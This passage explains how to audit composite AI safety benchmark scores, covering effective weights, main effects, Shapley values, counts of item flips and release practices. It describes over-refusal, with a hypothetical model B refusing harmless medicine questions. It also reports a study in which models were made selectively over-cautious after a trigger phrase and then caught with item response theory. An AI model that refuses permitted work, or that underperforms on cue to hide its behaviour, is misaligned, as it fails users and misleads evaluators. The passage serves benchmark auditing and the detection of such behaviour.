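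With the correlation included, the effective weight for refusing harmful requests is slightly negative. Models in this pool that refuse more harmful requests tend to have lower composites, because they lose more on harmless requests than they gain on harmful ones. But a model that refused more harmful requests and changed nothing else would still get a higher composite.

A saturated component has almost no effective weight because its scores barely vary. Its covariance with the composite can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

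$$|\varepsilon_k| \le w_k\,\frac{\text{sd}(x_k)}{\text{sd}(S)}$$

and the right-hand side approaches zero as the models' scores on the component converge. This is what happens to HELM Safety's three saturated datasets.

*StoreBench* reports each model's composite score under three weightings, which is enough to solve for the three component averages. The continuity average is about 1.0 for all seven models, within rounding. Continuity has a weight of 10% in the formula, but it adds the same 0.1 points to every model's score, so it has essentially no effect on the differences between models. The effective weights are therefore about 87% for business and 13% for reliability.

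Effective weights describe one pool of models and can change when the pool does. Adding a weaker model that often failed on continuity would make that component influential again. Noise also inflates effective weights. If a model's true score on the prompt injection test is 81, its measured score has a standard error of 3.9 points, so sampling error could account for about a quarter of that component's variance in the invented pool.

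### Stated weights and real influence in older rankings

Statisticians studied this problem in rankings of countries and universities long before anyone ranked chatbots. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured a component's influence by how much of the variation in the composite would disappear, on average, if that component could be held fixed:

$$M_k = \frac{\text{var}\big(E(S \mid x_k)\big)}{\text{var}(S)}$$

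This is called the main effect. When the component and the composite are linearly related, it equals the square of their correlation. Unlike an effective weight, it can't be negative, and it also works for curved relations.

They give the example of a dean who rates staff by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. Suppose the three scores have equal variances, teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications are unrelated to both. The main effects are then 23% for publications and 66% for each of the others. Staff could reasonably complain that publications hardly count, although the formula weights all three equally.

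The real indices had similar gaps. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement*'s 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20%, but its share was only 9% when Paruolo and colleagues rescaled the main effects to add up to 1. The two opinion surveys had a combined weight of 50% and a share of about 61%. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the stated weights ran from 11% to 33%, but all four main effects were between 78% and 84%. The four indicators were so strongly correlated that the weights hardly mattered.

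The Sustainable Society Index had the largest gap. It weighted "Sustainable use of resources" and "Sustainable World" equally, but holding the first fixed would remove roughly two thirds of the variation in the index, while holding the second fixed would remove less than a tenth. Negative correlations between the index's parts caused the difference.

Developers often can't fix this by changing an index's weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each component of five indices its stated importance. Four indices needed at least one negative weight, which would penalize countries or universities for doing well on something the index was supposed to reward. Positive weights would work for the Sustainable Society Index, but "Sustainable World" would need 41% and "Sustainable use of resources" only 16%.

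The gap between a component's weight and its influence is an error only if readers take weights to mean influence. In a weighted average, the weights set how many points on one component make up for a point lost on another. A developer who says that harmless requests count for 25% in this sense is right, even if that component is saturated.

A drawback of the main effect is that it also reflects a component's correlations with the others. If the dean removed administration from the formula, its effective weight would be zero, but its main effect would still be about 25% because administration would still predict the teaching score. An auditor who wants to know what goes into the score should use the effective weight, while the main effect is better for finding which component best predicts the overall ranking.

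### Varying every choice at once

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends two further analyses. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the results move when all the debatable choices vary together, and sensitivity analysis identifies which of those choices are responsible.

The handbook applies both to an eight-indicator index of technological achievement for 23 countries. In each simulation, a computer randomly chose how to rescale the data, which indicator to leave out (if any), how to average the indicators, how to set the weights and which of 20 experts to consult. On average, a country ended up almost three places from its original rank. Countries in the middle of the table moved most, as the middle models did in StoreBench.

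The table gives two shares for each choice. The share on its own is the main effect, now for a choice instead of a component. The other share also includes every interaction that involves the choice, so adding up this second share across all the choices gives more than 100%.

| Choice | Share of the variation on its own | Share including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging rule | 25% | 43% |
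| Which indicator to leave out | 15% | 44% |
| Expert | 7% | 40% |
| Method for setting weights | 4% | 33% |
| Rescaling | 0% | 1% |

Half the variation comes from interactions between choices, so an auditor who varied one choice at a time would miss that half. For example, the method for setting weights seems to have little effect until it is combined with particular experts and averaging rules. The ranking was much more stable when the handbook repeated the analysis using only a weighted average.

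For a safety score, the list of choices could include the judge, the auditor and the rule for invalid replies. But the results depend on which options go on the list. If the developer would never use the worst component as the overall score, including it as an option makes the ranking look less certain than it is.

The OECD also checked whether every indicator was necessary. Telephones and electricity had the smallest direct influence on the scores, and 18 of the 23 countries kept the same rank when both were dropped. But another method in the handbook, which also credits an indicator for its correlations with others, gave telephones the second-largest share of the eight indicators, at 15.8%. A publisher who reports that a component "accounts for" some share of a score should therefore name the method used to calculate it.

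### Shapley values for scores that don't simply add up

Multiplying a component's change by its weight gives its contribution to the change in the composite score only when that score is a weighted average. With a geometric mean, each component's contribution also depends on the values of the others. Suppose a model improves from 25 to 100 on refusing harmful requests and from 64 to 81 on answering harmless ones. Its geometric mean rises from 40 to 90, but how those 50 points are divided between the two components depends on which new value the auditor substitutes first.

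| Order of the changes | Credit to harmful requests | Credit to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful first (40 → 80 → 90) | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless first (40 → 45 → 90) | 45 | 5 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 42.5 | 7.5 |

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages a component's credit over every possible order. For *K* components,

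$$\phi_k = \sum_{T \subseteq \{1,\dots,K\} \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{k\}) - v(T)\big]$$

where *v*(*T*) is the composite when the components in the set *T* have the new model's scores and the rest still have the old model's. The values always add up to the total change. For a weighted average they equal the ordinary contributions, since the order makes no difference.

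The calculation is easy for four components, which have 16 possible sets. An audit with 40 scales has about a trillion sets, so an auditor would average over a random sample of orders instead. For models A and B, the geometric mean rises by about 0.9 points. The Shapley values are about +1.1, −1.5, +0.3 and +1.0, which are close to the ordinary contributions.

Two changes can receive equal Shapley values even though neither would have had any effect alone. Suppose the composite is the lower of two component scores, and both components rise from 60 to 80. The composite rises by 20 and each change gets a Shapley value of 10, but improving only one component would have left the composite at 60. The auditor should report *v*(*T*) for each change made on its own alongside the Shapley values.

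Neither Shapley values nor ordinary contributions identify causes. In the audit of A and B, harmful requests contribute +1.25 points and harmless ones −1.50, but a single change in training may have produced both figures by making B stricter with both kinds of request. If so, that strictness lowered the composite by 0.25, and B's lead comes entirely from truthfulness and prompt injection. Those two components together contribute 1.25 points, with a standard error of about 1.55, so chance could easily explain the lead.

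The developer can test this explanation by training a version of B without the extra refusal training and running the same four components on it. If that version answers more harmless requests and refuses fewer harmful ones than B does, strictness caused both changes. Readers can't work out the cause from the published scores of A and B alone.

### Which items changed

A component score doesn't show which items a model passed. When both models have answered the same items, an auditor can list the items whose results changed. The change in the component score is the number of items that went from fail to pass, minus the number that went from pass to fail, divided by the total number of items.

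Suppose the results on the 400 harmless requests are as follows:

| | B answers | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A answers | 310 | 30 |
| A refuses | 6 | 54 |

B lost 30 items and gained 6, and the net loss of 24 accounts for the six-point fall. If the two models were equally likely to answer, a split at least this uneven among the 36 changed items would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. As in the earlier paired analysis, the fall would now be statistically significant after correction for four comparisons.

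The auditor can then read the 30 lost items. If 20 of them mention medicines, the developer knows what to fix, and the hospital has a strong reason to avoid B. Reading the replies also shows whether the model changed or the judge misread an opening apology as a refusal. A pattern found this way could be a coincidence, so the developer should test it on new questions about medicines.

Many items can also flip when the score barely moves. B's one-point gain on truthfulness is a net gain of four items out of 400, which could be 44 gained and 40 lost. Even 84 flips wouldn't show that the models differ. If the test were as noisy as TruthfulQA, where a quarter of the marks change between runs, two runs of the same model would differ on about 100 items.

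An auditor therefore needs to rerun each model to know how many flips to expect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this kind of baseline to check whether online services were still running the models they claimed to run. They collected replies from 16 services on 500 selected items each and compared them with earlier replies from the claimed models. To interpret the mismatches, they first measured how often a service's own replies to the same item differed.

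The pattern of passes can also be suspicious when the total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, in some runs only on their weakest category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. They then used item response theory to look for models that failed easy items while passing hard ones. This caught at least 80% of the selective cases, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. A model that was extra cautious on every item would look like a normal strict model, so detecting it requires an earlier score for comparison.

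Differential item functioning, which compares groups of equally able models, is better than a list of flips for finding items that favour one developer.

### What outsiders need for an audit

Outsiders can run only the checks that the published data allow.

| What the publisher releases | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|
| Component scores, weights, and rules for rescaling and missing results | Contributions, leave-one-out checks, reweighting and Shapley values |
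| Component scores for every model in the pool | Effective weights and main effects |
| Marks for each item, with labels for items from the same template | Paired errors, clustering and flips |
| The replies or transcripts | Regrading with another judge |
| Exact versions of the models, test, judge and auditor, with all prompts and settings | Separating a change in the model from a change in the test |
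| Repeated runs | Expected flips between runs of one model |

Stewart and colleagues could audit HELM Safety from outside because Stanford publishes a version number, the exact names of both judges, and the judges' scores for every item.

The judge's instructions also affect the score, so knowing the judge's name isn't enough. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) graded the same replies from six models with 12 different judge prompts. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, and tau between the rankings averaged 0.89, but models in the middle swapped ranks. On HarmBench's copyright items, the rate of replies judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points depending on the prompt. Those items make up a quarter of HarmBench, so that difference alone could move the overall rate by about ten points.

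The settings for the tested models also matter. Pal lists a different default randomness setting for several of the twelve models, and for some of them a gateway service chose which company ran the model. Readers can therefore see that these differences might affect the comparison. Pal also notes that some of the reported rates of unclear replies can't come from exactly 400 replies, and that the error bars for some models imply about 370. Marks for each item would show how many replies each rate covers.

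A publisher can check its release by recalculating the published scores from the released data. *CogArena* and *SlopBench* both report that this reproduces their stored scores exactly. An exact match shows that outsiders are auditing the same number that the publisher announced, but not that the scores are valid.

Publishing everything is risky because developers could train on the released items and some replies contain dangerous instructions. A publisher can instead release the marks under anonymous item numbers, with a topic and template label for each item. Outsiders could then do every calculation in the audit of A and B and count flips by topic, while a few trusted auditors read the items and replies.
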